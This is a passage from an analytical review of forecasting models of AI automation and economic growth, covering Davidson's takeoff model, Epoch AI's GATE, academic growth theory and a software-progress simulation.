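AI can first readily automate 20 percent of tasks in 2036 in the original interactive model and in 2026 in the rerun. If AI can now readily automate between 1 and 20 percent of tasks, the 2036 date looks late unless progress slows sharply, and the 2026 date looks slightly early.

No one can yet check how long it takes to go from partial to full automation, because full automation has not been reached. At the measured growth rate of 12-fold a year, human effort alone would cover four orders of magnitude in 3.7 years, instead of the eight years in Davidson's toy calculation, so AI would hardly need to speed up research for the transition to take three years. But that growth may not last. The rerun's author expects energy to become a serious constraint at around $10^{29}$ physical FLOP, a level that training runs would reach in late 2028 if they grew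 fivefold a year from Grok 4.

The speed-up from automated research is also hard to see so far. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capabilities, and the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Davidson guessed that automating 20 percent of AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. If index points tracked effective compute, that would raise the pace from 14 points a year to 18. The difference over six months would be only two points, which one strong or weak release could hide.

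If AI did pass 20 percent of research tasks in August 2026, the model's median of 4.3 years would put full automation of research at the end of 2030. The 10th and 90th percentiles would put it in 2028 and 2041. All three dates assume the original growth rates and no deliberate slowdown.

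## Epoch's GATE model

In the 2023 model, Davidson sets the growth of spending by hand, with faster rates after wake-up. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead calculates the path of investment that would give people the most valuable stream of consumption over the coming decades, and derives AI progress from that path.

The model has three linked modules. The first calculates how much effective compute results from spending on chips and on research into chips and algorithms. The second uses effective compute to calculate the share of labour tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. The third, a macroeconomic module, calculates world output from people, digital workers and physical capital, and some of that output pays for more compute.

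GATE's tasks include all labour, whereas Davidson's 2023 model counts only cognitive tasks. According to the announcement of *GATE*, the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, although in practice many tasks would need robots. Going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks therefore means automating more kinds of work in GATE than in Davidson's model, and GATE probably makes the physical work too easy to automate.

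### The planner

A hypothetical planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. The planner also decides how much of the world's compute trains AI and how much runs it. The aim is to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty u\big(c(t)\big)\,e^{(g_L-\beta)t}\,dt, \qquad u(c)=\frac{1-c^{1-\eta}}{\eta-1}$$

Here $c(t)$ is consumption per person at time $t$, and $u$ is the value people get from it. The discount rate $\beta$, 5 percent a year by default, makes later consumption count for less. Population growth $g_L$, 0.25 percent a year, offsets a little of this discounting because more people will be alive to consume. The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37 percent as much to someone twice as rich.

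Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ discourage giving up consumption now for a richer future, but the planner does it anyway because the potential gain is so large. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's annual labour compensation at about $50 trillion, much of which AI would capture under full automation. Suppose full automation is ten years away and an investment today would bring it forward by one year. The gain is up to $50 trillion at that date, or $30 trillion today after discounting at 5 percent a year. Spending $25 trillion to get it could be worthwhile, though the gain is smaller once we account for richer people valuing extra consumption less.

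The planner also knows from the start how much effective compute every task requires. Investment therefore jumps in the first simulated year, before AI has produced much of value, whereas investors in Davidson's model wait for evidence of AI's potential.

To find the best plan, the software chooses five numbers for each of 160 simulated years. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts all 800 numbers in whatever direction raises the planner's total. This method can get stuck on a plan that is not the best one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls the method "clunky", and Epoch AI's documentation for the model advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result persists.

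### From effective compute to automated tasks

In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

$$f(C) = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

$C$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, $T$ is the amount needed to automate all tasks, and $f_0$ is the share of tasks that machines can already do when the simulation starts. $\Delta$ is the effective FLOP gap in orders of magnitude. The formula applies when $C$ is between $T/10^{\Delta}$ and $T$. Below that range the share stays at $f_0$, and above it the share is 100 percent.

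With a gap of 4 OOMs, an initial share of 10 percent and a requirement of $10^{36}$ effective FLOP for full automation, the share of tasks AI can do stays at 10 percent until training runs reach $10^{32}$. Each further OOM adds 22.5 percentage points, so AI can do 32.5 percent of tasks at $10^{33}$, 55 percent at $10^{34}$ and 77.5 percent at $10^{35}$.

These 4 OOMs start at 10 percent, while Davidson's start at 20 percent. AI passes 20 percent at about $10^{32.4}$ in this example, which leaves only 3.6 OOMs to full automation. To reproduce Davidson's 4 OOMs, a user would have to enter a gap of 4.5.

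By default, the requirement is $10^{36.5}$ FLOP and the initial share is 10 percent. Epoch AI expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the requirement, which is 10.8 OOMs. The default fraction is 0.55, so the gap is about 5.9 OOMs, of which 5.3 lie between 20 and 100 percent. The paper's appendix is inconsistent, because it also defines the fraction with a formula that starts from 20 percent, which would put all 5.9 OOMs between 20 and 100 percent. Under either definition, the gap between 20 and 100 percent is wider than Davidson's best guess.

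Because the gap is a fraction of the total distance, making full automation harder also widens the gap. Raising the requirement by one OOM delays the first new task by 0.45 OOMs and widens the gap by 0.55 OOMs. Across the ranges that Epoch AI allows for the two inputs, the gap runs from about 3 to about 12 OOMs, so the model does not reduce the uncertainty about this distance.

The default requirement also seems too high under the model's own assumptions. It comes from Cotra's biological estimates, which assume 2020 algorithms, but the model measures software efficiency from the start of 2025. The appendix doesn't correct for the five years in between. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, the rate the model assumes for 2025, the requirement should be about 1.5 OOMs lower.

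### Trading training for inference

AI can make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer on each task, which developers call inference. The model multiplies training compute by a factor that depends on the extra inference, $\iota$:

$$C_{\text{capability}} = C_{\text{training}} \times \iota^{1/m}$$

With the default $m = 2$, a hundredfold increase in inference substitutes for a tenfold increase in training. The largest allowed value of $\iota$ is $10^5$, which is equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. A model from a training run of $10^{34}$ can therefore do every task, even though the nominal requirement is $10^{36.5}$.

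A digital worker on the hardest task needs at least $10^{24}$ effective FLOP a year, which is close to Davidson's guess for running an AGI. At the limit of the tradeoff, it needs $10^{29}$, more than the roughly $10^{28}$ a year that the whole world has for running AI when the simulation starts.

The automated share in the formula includes a task as soon as AI can do it at any price. Davidson counts a task only when there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it, so the automated share in the planner's world could reach 100 percent well before full automation in his sense. The trade lowers every threshold by the same 2.5 OOMs, so automation comes earlier but the gap does not narrow.

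Epoch AI published a review of GATE by the economist Ben Golub, who wanted a clearer justification for this trade-off. In GATE, a better-trained system needs less computation to do a hard task because a weaker one has to think for longer. Golub points out that the largest models usually cost the most for each piece of text they produce, so they must need far less text to finish the job. That may be true of hard tasks, but it is doubtful for easy ones. GATE's developers recognise that small models can be cheaper for simple work, but in GATE a bigger training run never increases the computation needed to do a task.

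### Limits on the supply of compute

Chip factories take about two years to build, so the model charges the planner extra for growing fast. If the world adds chips equal to a fraction $x$ of its existing computing power in a year, the cost relative to the normal price is

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

The default values are $a = 2$ years and $\chi = 4$.

| Computing power added in a year, relative to the stock | Cost relative to the normal price |
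|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

For ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, doubling the stock in a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price.

The penalty for chips looks too severe. If the stock of AI chips has grown nearly as fast as chip sales, which rise 2.5-fold a year, it has more than doubled each year. The formula implies that growth this fast should cost over ten times the normal price, but buyers have been getting more performance per dollar. Chipmakers may have managed this by shifting factories from other products to AI chips. That source of growth will run out, so the formula could still be accurate for a much larger expansion.

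*GATE* also assumes that chips wear out, with the world losing 30 percent of its computing power a year. It bases this rate on the failure rate of processors in Titan, an American supercomputer, where they lasted 2.8 years on average. If nobody bought new chips, physical computing power would halve in about 2.3 years, but effective compute would keep growing because software at first improves at 70 percent a year. In the model, better software improves every installed chip, while better hardware improves only new purchases. Golub thinks this difference is one of the model's main contributions, and he knows of no earlier economic model that includes it.

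In GATE, hardware efficiency can improve by at most 5 orders of magnitude from its 2025 level, and software efficiency by at most 4. As each approaches its limit, the model multiplies its growth rate by the fraction of those orders of magnitude that remains. After a hundredfold gain, for example, software improves half as fast as it otherwise would, and after a thousandfold gain, a quarter as fast. Because chips give off heat, the model also limits total computation to an amount that corresponds to using 1 percent of the energy the Earth radiates in a year.

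The software ceiling is the most questionable of these. The appendix gives three arguments for its value. A theoretical minimum for image recognition suggests that today's training could become 10 OOMs more efficient, and a comparison with human learning suggests 12. The third argument is only that algorithms have improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014 and could plausibly do so again. Epoch AI set the default near that figure, at 4 OOMs in one place and 5 in another, and calls it highly speculative.

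### Growth before full automation

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, report that under its default settings world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, which economists often call explosive, requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to see such fast growth so far from full automation, and they conclude that the tasks left to people limit economic growth less than sceptics believe.

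A short calculation shows where the 20 percent comes from. With the default substitution parameter of −0.65 and unlimited digital workers, going from 10 to 30 percent automation raises the combined output of all labour tasks by a factor of 1.89. Labour tasks have an exponent of 0.65 in the production function, so total output rises by a factor of 1.51 with physical capital held fixed. Output therefore grows by 23 percent a year if the change takes two years, or about 4 percent a year if it takes ten.

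The growth rate at 30 percent automation therefore depends mostly on how fast AI reaches that level. Even with a much stronger bottleneck, $\rho = -2$, the same change over two years would produce growth of 13 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho are right that bottlenecks matter little at this stage, but slow automation would also prevent explosive growth. Automation in the default run is fast because the planner spends so much, so the link between 30 percent automation and 20 percent growth would not hold if investment stayed at today's rate.

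The developers thought the default results too aggressive and added three optional frictions:

- An "R&D wedge" makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, since companies capture only part of the value of what they discover.
- Investor uncertainty makes the planner doubt that AI can ever automate everything.
- A ban on changing jobs keeps workers whose task AI takes over from moving to another.

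With all three switched on, output grows by 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

This is a weaker test of the result than it seems, because the uncertainty disappears partway through. In the run with frictions, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks. The optimistic and pessimistic possibilities look the same up to that point, so the planner learns nothing until automation passes it, and is then certain that full automation is possible. Real investors would probably still wonder at 40 percent automation whether AI could do the remaining tasks.

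Epoch AI does not state how long the default run takes to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks. The closest figures are in the announcement of *GATE*, where the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade and even conservative settings provide enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. For comparison, effective compute in the largest training runs has recently grown about 12-fold a year. At that rate, covering 5.3 OOMs would take almost five years. This estimate does not come from the model, whose planner would spend far more on compute than anyone does now.

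### What happens after full automation

Before full automation, people are the scarce input, and investment cannot quickly produce more of them. Afterwards, digital workers can do everything people do, and the planner can add more by buying chips. Doubling both chips and ordinary capital doubles output, and the larger output can be invested in the next doubling. The growth rate therefore stays high, but it levels off because *GATE* leaves out technological progress outside AI and because chips and algorithms approach their limits.

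The heat limit is too high to matter at first. With software at its ceiling, the largest possible stock of chips could run more than 500 million digital workers for every person now in the labour force, even on the hardest tasks.

In GATE, training stops being useful once the largest run reaches $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP. AI can already do every task by then, and a larger run wouldn't reduce the compute needed to perform any of them. A planner who cares only about consumption then puts all the compute into digital workers. The largest training run therefore stops growing at the point where Davidson expects the fastest progress.

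This halt occurs because the model includes no tasks that people cannot do, so the planner has no reason to train AI that could do them. It is therefore not evidence about whether AI will stop improving at the human level. Training a system that could design a drug no human team would find would be worth a great deal, but the planner's calculation cannot include that value.

### Why the model has no software intelligence explosion

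Progress before full automation is also slower than in the 2023 model, because *GATE* measures research input in money rather than labour. The developers chose this to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately, and they argue that money becomes a more suitable measure as AI does more of the work.

AI changes how much research a dollar buys, but GATE does not account for this. The model assumes that a research dollar has the same effect whether it pays for an hour of a person's time or runs a thousand copies of an AI, so better software can speed up research only by enlarging the economy.

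Extra spending speeds up research only slightly. Epoch AI obtained the exponent on research spending, 0.14, by multiplying the effect of extra labour on progress in the chess engine Stockfish, 0.4, by 0.35 to convert labour into money. Doubling the budget raises the pace of research by only 10 percent. To double the pace, the planner has to increase spending 141-fold, from the initial $5 billion a year to about $700 billion.

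Davidson's simulation has software doubling about five times a year just before full automation. In Epoch AI's model, software starts out doubling about once a year. Reaching five doublings a year would take around $460 trillion of annual research spending, more than four times the world's output in 2025, even if improvements never became harder to find. According to Potlogea and Ho, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by more than 1,000 percent a year. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, cannot happen in the model.

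Under the default settings, even an instant jump to the software ceiling would not be enough for full automation. If the world used all its initial $10^{28}$ FLOP a year for training, 4 OOMs of better software would raise a one-year run to the equivalent of $10^{32}$ FLOP, and the most extreme use of inference would raise that to $10^{34.5}$. This is still 2 OOMs short of the requirement, and the rest would have to come from more or better chips.

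GATE leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development by doing research, so the lack of a sudden rise in capabilities in its simulations isn't evidence that one won't happen. The simulations do show that, under the model's assumptions, enough investment in chips can produce explosive economic growth without this mechanism.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2027

In GATE's default run, the recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. (The announcement gave nearly $20 trillion.) Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), puts the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. The recommended investment is about 60 times that amount, though the $410 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out investment by other companies.

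In GATE, when chip purchases far exceed the existing stock, their total cost rises with the fourth power of the quantity, so a hundredfold increase in spending buys only about three times as many chips. The extra money would therefore buy far fewer than 60 times as many, and much of the $25 trillion would go to the added cost of buying them quickly.

The default run has world output growing by 23 percent in 2027. Output has been growing at about 3 percent a year, and Potlogea and Ho call the 23 percent figure extremely unlikely to be correct. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand before going through the paper. Benzell pointed out that average output would have to rise by 23 percent across the whole economy, including in places where people still mine ore by hand.

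The growth forecast for 2027 depends on the huge investment forecast for 2025, which didn't happen. Ordinary growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of how much output a given amount of automation adds. The failure is in the investment forecast, which assumes a planner who behaves very differently from actual investors.

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the difference:

- AI companies capture only a small part of the benefits they create.
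- Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits.
- Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work.
- People may dislike unfamiliar risks, follow one another, or assume that the future will resemble the past.

Epoch tested some of the factors on this list. The R&D wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, probably because it lowers the planner's estimate of the returns to research but not to chips. Adding investor uncertainty cuts investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. Epoch does not know which factor explains the rest.

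They conclude that the world may well be investing too little in AI. The comparison supports this only weakly, because a planner who is certain that $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP will automate all labour, and who counts the whole benefit to humanity, should spend far more than a company that is unsure of both the technology and its share of the profits. If full automation required much more compute, or data that nobody had collected, the companies would have been right to be cautious.

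The automation curve can be tested separately, and the default version seems to put automation too late. With maximum use of inference, AI takes over its first new task when training runs reach about $10^{28}$ effective FLOP, roughly 230 times the largest run at the start of 2025. At 12-fold growth a year, that happens in early 2027. The default curve therefore implies that AI would not become able to do any additional tasks in 2025 or 2026, yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects, rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year. Lowering the requirement to allow for software progress since 2020 would remove much of this conflict and would also make the whole crossing happen earlier.

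Epoch AI warns in the documentation that GATE's outputs are not its own forecasts. They show what would follow if the model's assumptions held and if AI needed only more computation and better algorithms to improve. The developers trust the general patterns much more than the specific numbers. The claim that investment can run far ahead of AI's revenue can reasonably be treated as a general pattern, but the time from partial to full automation is a specific number that depends directly on the inputs they trust least.

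### Objections to the task structure

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin mainly object that GATE models the supply of compute in great detail but gives much less detail on what compute can do. They call the shape of the automation curve "made up". They describe it as an S-curve, but it is a straight line with a corner at each end. The objection applies to either shape because nobody has measured how the share of tasks automated rises between the two endpoints.

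Epoch AI had some basis for setting the initial share of automated tasks at 10 percent, so critics are not quite fair to mock it as a number from nowhere. Epoch worked backwards from the fraction of world output spent on computing, about 0.1 percent by the 2000s, to the share of automated tasks that would make such spending sensible in the model. It also cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation changed the task content of American production by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017. But the first estimate depends on the model's own assumptions, and the second measures a change over thirty years, not the total share of tasks that machines can do.

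A more serious problem is that one number, $\rho$, describes how well any task can make up for any other. Benzell asks how anyone would estimate it for trimming hedges and driving a bus. Some pairs of tasks are useless without each other, while others are barely related. Fradkin gives the example of their podcast's transcript, which software now produces. Without the software, they would have gone without a transcript. Automating that task saved no labour and added a little value, whereas in the model every automated task frees people who were doing essential work.

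Golub's strongest criticism, in the review Epoch AI published, is that $\rho$ also stays constant over time. AI that handles routine work can make experienced employees more valuable by letting them get more done, but more capable AI may later supervise or replace them. The same person would then complement AI early in the transition and compete with it near the end. Epoch AI took its value of $\rho$ from studies of past substitution between labour and capital. If roles change in this way, that value could be badly wrong for the later part of the transition, when the strength of the bottleneck affects output most.

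Golub would also like the model to include taxes, subsidies and harms. The R&D wedge can only make research less attractive to the planner, but companies racing for a monopoly may invest more than is good for society, and they don't bear the risks that AI creates for everyone else. A planner who accounted for the risk of losing control of AI might choose to automate more slowly, even if faster automation would raise consumption.

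## Growth models from academic economics

The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both build on academic growth theory, which treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. Economists have worked out the conditions under which automation makes growth explode, but they rarely forecast when those conditions will hold. Their models also measure output, which can rise without AI becoming smarter, for example when companies run more copies of it.

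### From steady growth to explosive growth

People have been automating work for at least 200 years, yet growth was fairly constant for most of the twentieth century. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show how growth could stay constant even as machines take over nearly all tasks. Their model combines tasks with a CES function in which $\rho$ is below zero. If machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and output grows at a steady rate. In their simulation, workers still earn about two thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

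This changes once machines can do every task involved in producing goods. Output is then $Y = AK$, where $K$ is the stock of machines and $A$ is output per machine, and it grows at the rate

$$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, $s$ is the share of output invested, and $\delta$ is the rate at which machines wear out. As $A$ rises, output growth rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type I explosion. The acceleration can still be slow. With $s$ at 20 percent, $\delta$ at 5 percent, $g$ at 2 percent and $A$ at 0.4, output grows by 5 percent a year. $A$ takes 35 years to double, and output then grows by 13 percent a year.

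Automating all of research can produce a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. In the simplest case, technology improves according to

$$\dot A = A^{1+\varepsilon}$$

An explosion requires a positive $\varepsilon$, which is the same condition as returns above 1 in the software feedback loop. Output in the equation then becomes infinite after $1/(\varepsilon g_0)$ years, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this takes 100 years if initial growth is 2 percent and 10 years if it is 20 percent. Real output cannot be infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but growth could become extremely fast first.

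Both explosions require complete automation when $\rho$ is below zero. If tasks are easier to substitute, automating half the tasks in production and half in research can be enough, provided new ideas raise output strongly. (Phil Trammell found an error in the original proof of this and supplied a correct one.) But if tasks are this easy to substitute, an unlimited supply of a single automated task would also make total output unlimited, which is hard to believe.

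### One task that stays hard

Even a superintelligence might not cause either kind of explosion. If it made productivity unlimited in most tasks but couldn't improve the rest, the tasks it couldn't improve would limit total output. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants. Economic growth did not speed up as computers got faster.

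Growth depends on whether machines can do the hard task at all. If only people can do it, the size of the workforce limits output. If machines can do it but never get better at it, people can still build more machines, so output can grow quickly, though its growth rate stays constant.

One version of the model separates cognitive productivity from physical productivity. A self-improving AI can drive cognitive productivity to infinity while physical tasks still limit output. Output explodes only if the AI also improves physical technology fast enough. An intelligence explosion therefore may not show up in economic statistics right away.

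The model takes the path of automation as given, so it gives no dates and can't estimate the time from partial to full automation. It does show that automating the last few percent of tasks could affect growth more than automating all the earlier ones. The cognitive productivity term is its closest equivalent to a measure of AI capability, but it has no scale that would show when AI becomes vastly superhuman.

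### Whether tasks have a maximum difficulty

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computation a machine needs to perform them, instead of taking the path of automation as given. The tasks are very small, such as reading a student's expression during a lecture. An "automation index" marks the hardest task that machines can do, and it grows exponentially at a rate the model's user chooses.

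This is a compute-centric model, but it measures a different kind of compute from Davidson's. He asks how much computation it takes to train AI that can do a task, whereas Korinek and Suh ask how much it takes to do the task. Their evidence for exponential growth mixes the two, since it includes the computation used in training runs, which had been doubling about every six months. That trend is weak evidence of how fast the index should rise.

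The result depends mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. The human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, which suggests they do. If so, an index that grows exponentially will pass the maximum on a definite date, and automation will be complete. Davidson's model and *GATE* both assume a maximum, since each sets a fixed requirement for full automation. If difficulty has no maximum, some tasks always remain unautomated. Even with a maximum, people might refuse to let machines replace judges or priests, which would have the same effect on the economy.

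Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", difficulty has no maximum and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Full automation never arrives, and output and wages grow about as fast as they did in advanced countries over the past century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, difficulty has a maximum and full automation arrives within 20 years.
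- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation arrives within five years.
- In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones.

Growth in the AGI scenarios, especially the aggressive one, is up to about ten times as fast as in business as usual. If business as usual means 2 percent a year, that is about 20 percent. The AGI dates are inputs that Korinek and Suh took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. These timelines run from the start of the simulation rather than from 20 percent automation, so the transition from partial to full automation could be shorter.

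The economy can start to behave as if automation were complete before machines can do every task. Suppose there are enough machines to do nine times as much work as all the people. Output is highest when every task gets the same amount of work, so people, with a tenth of the total capacity, can cover a tenth of the tasks. While machines can do fewer than 90 percent of tasks, workers are scarce and wages are high. Once machines can do more than 90 percent, there are more people than the remaining tasks need, and the surplus workers compete with machines. Wages collapse, and output rises in proportion to the combined capacity of people and machines.

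Building more machines can reverse a collapse in wages. If the machines could do 99 times as much work as people, workers would stay scarce until machines could do 99 percent of tasks. This is why wages collapse and later recover in the scenario with a long tail. A collapse in wages would therefore be poor evidence that full automation was close.

Korinek and Suh also extend the model to research and scarce resources. Automating enough research can make growth explode, while a fixed supply of minerals can make it stagnate. Neither extension accounts for superhuman ability, because the model, like *GATE*, includes only tasks that people can do.

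### AI workers that companies can build

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI could raise economic growth from today's 3 percent a year to about 30 percent, a roughly tenfold increase like the one the Industrial Revolution brought. They identify three reasons to think it could.

The first reason is that companies can build AI workers as they build machines, and this also keeps growth high in *GATE* after full automation. Because some of these workers do research and find new ideas, doubling workers and machines together more than doubles output. The second reason is that the AI workforce could grow very fast. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs \$100,000 and the worker adds \$60,000 a year after running costs. Owners who reinvest half of that \$60,000 can grow their AI workforce by 30 percent a year, as long as additional workers remain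 equally valuable.

The third reason for explosive growth is the speed of automation. If AI takes over much of the world's work in a short time, output also rises in a short time. The review does not estimate how long the transition from partial to full automation would take.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, and slow automation. They conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Regulators might respond strongly, and land, energy and capital may be hard to accumulate quickly. If electricity supply could grow by only 10 percent a year, for instance, the AI workforce in the example could grow by 30 percent a year only if power use per worker fell by about 15 percent a year.

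This seems a fair conclusion for a world where AI can replace people in nearly all work. But we can't infer much from it about what AI could do beyond that point, because thirty percent growth could come entirely from AI workers no smarter than people. Erdil and Besiroglu also list the economic value of superhuman abilities among their uncertainties.

### The arithmetic of weak links

The most developed form of the bottleneck argument comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They describe tasks as links in a chain, where the weakest link limits the strength of the whole. Suppose AI makes productivity unlimited in tasks that now account for a share $s$ of GDP, and everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

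$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is another way to express $\rho$, since $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Jones and Tonetti use $\sigma = 0.3$, or $\rho \approx -2.3$, which implies a much stronger bottleneck than Davidson's $\rho$ of −0.5.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Now suppose AI does all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, and this work makes up half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Output would then be multiplied by $1.5^{0.43}$, a rise of only 19 percent (the draft gives 18). The table applies the same formula to a stronger and a weaker bottleneck.

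| Share of GDP with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

The example understates the gain from automating cognitive work because it leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, physical labour would double and output would rise by 48 percent at $\sigma = 0.3$. Retraining them would take years, so the initial gain probably lies between 19 and 48 percent.

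Evidence for the low elasticity of substitution between tasks is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, but they show that this is a different quantity when companies can change which tasks they automate. The gain from the last stage of automation ranges from 3.6 to 400 times, depending on the elasticity chosen.

A strong bottleneck limits how much output can rise, but doesn't by itself rule out a brief period of explosive growth. If AI made productivity unlimited in 95 percent of the economy within three years, output would grow by more than 50 percent a year during that time, even at $\sigma = 0.3$.

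### How fast the weak links disappear

To estimate the speed of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The list includes work that people did generations ago, such as tilling soil by hand, whereas the tasks Davidson considers are mostly among the 19 percent that people still do. The 81 percent therefore does not mean that AI has nearly completed the transition from partial to full automation that he models.

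Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, or 4.2 percent in the computer industry. If these rates stayed constant, raising the automated share of today's human work from a fifth to nine tenths would take about 120 years at the average rate and 50 at the computer industry's, compared with Davidson's estimate of three years.

In the simulation, automation speeds up because higher output pays for more research, which produces better machines. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. For about 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people, so past growth can't show whether the last tasks can be automated. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task and falls to about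 0.5 percent a year if they don't.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Slides by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give 13 percent for 2040. However, the simulation in Jones and Tonetti's draft starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate.

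These forecasts depend on fragile measurements. Jones and Tonetti use ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that figure would drop to 0.1 if the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate. Long-run growth is also sensitive to small errors. When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, long-run growth is $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ measures the strength of the feedback from automation to research. With $n$ at 1 percent, their historical value of $\Phi = 0.95$ gives growth of 19 percent a year, while 0.90 gives 9 percent. Growth explodes for any $\Phi$ above 1, and in the computer case $\Phi$ is about 2.

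AI could improve faster than in either of the two cases that Jones and Tonetti describe as extremes. In the computer case, machine productivity at first doubles about every seven years, whereas the effective compute of the largest training runs has been growing about 12-fold a year. A huge gain in compute may add little productivity, but the comparison still shows that the computer industry's history is not an upper limit on how fast AI can take over tasks.

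A reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), makes a similar objection. Its author expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and argues that the size of $\sigma$ stops mattering once people no longer do any of the essential tasks. That follows from Jones and Tonetti's equations if machines keep improving at every task, but energy and natural limits could still hold back output. The disagreement is mainly about when robots will match people at physical work. The reply bases its early date largely on extending the trend in AI benchmarks to physical tasks.

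Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. Their forecast is compatible with superintelligence arriving in that period. Jones and Tonetti's model also can't determine whether superintelligence will arrive, because it measures how much machines produce at a fixed set of tasks, not whether they can do things no person can.

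Weak links may also make capable AI more dangerous. As Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, damage to a single essential link can be very costly. A criminal with AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system, even if bottlenecks in physical work kept economic growth close to normal.

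## A model of software progress alone

In 2025, researchers at the organisation Forethought studied how fast AI would improve if it did all AI research and nobody added any chips. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden then built a simulation to estimate how fast progress would become and how much would occur before it ran out.

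### Where the simulation starts

Replacing each AI researcher with one slightly better system would have very different effects from replacing each with a million far better ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore start their simulation when AI can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. They assume that the developer never pauses to let people understand the results or check that they are safe.

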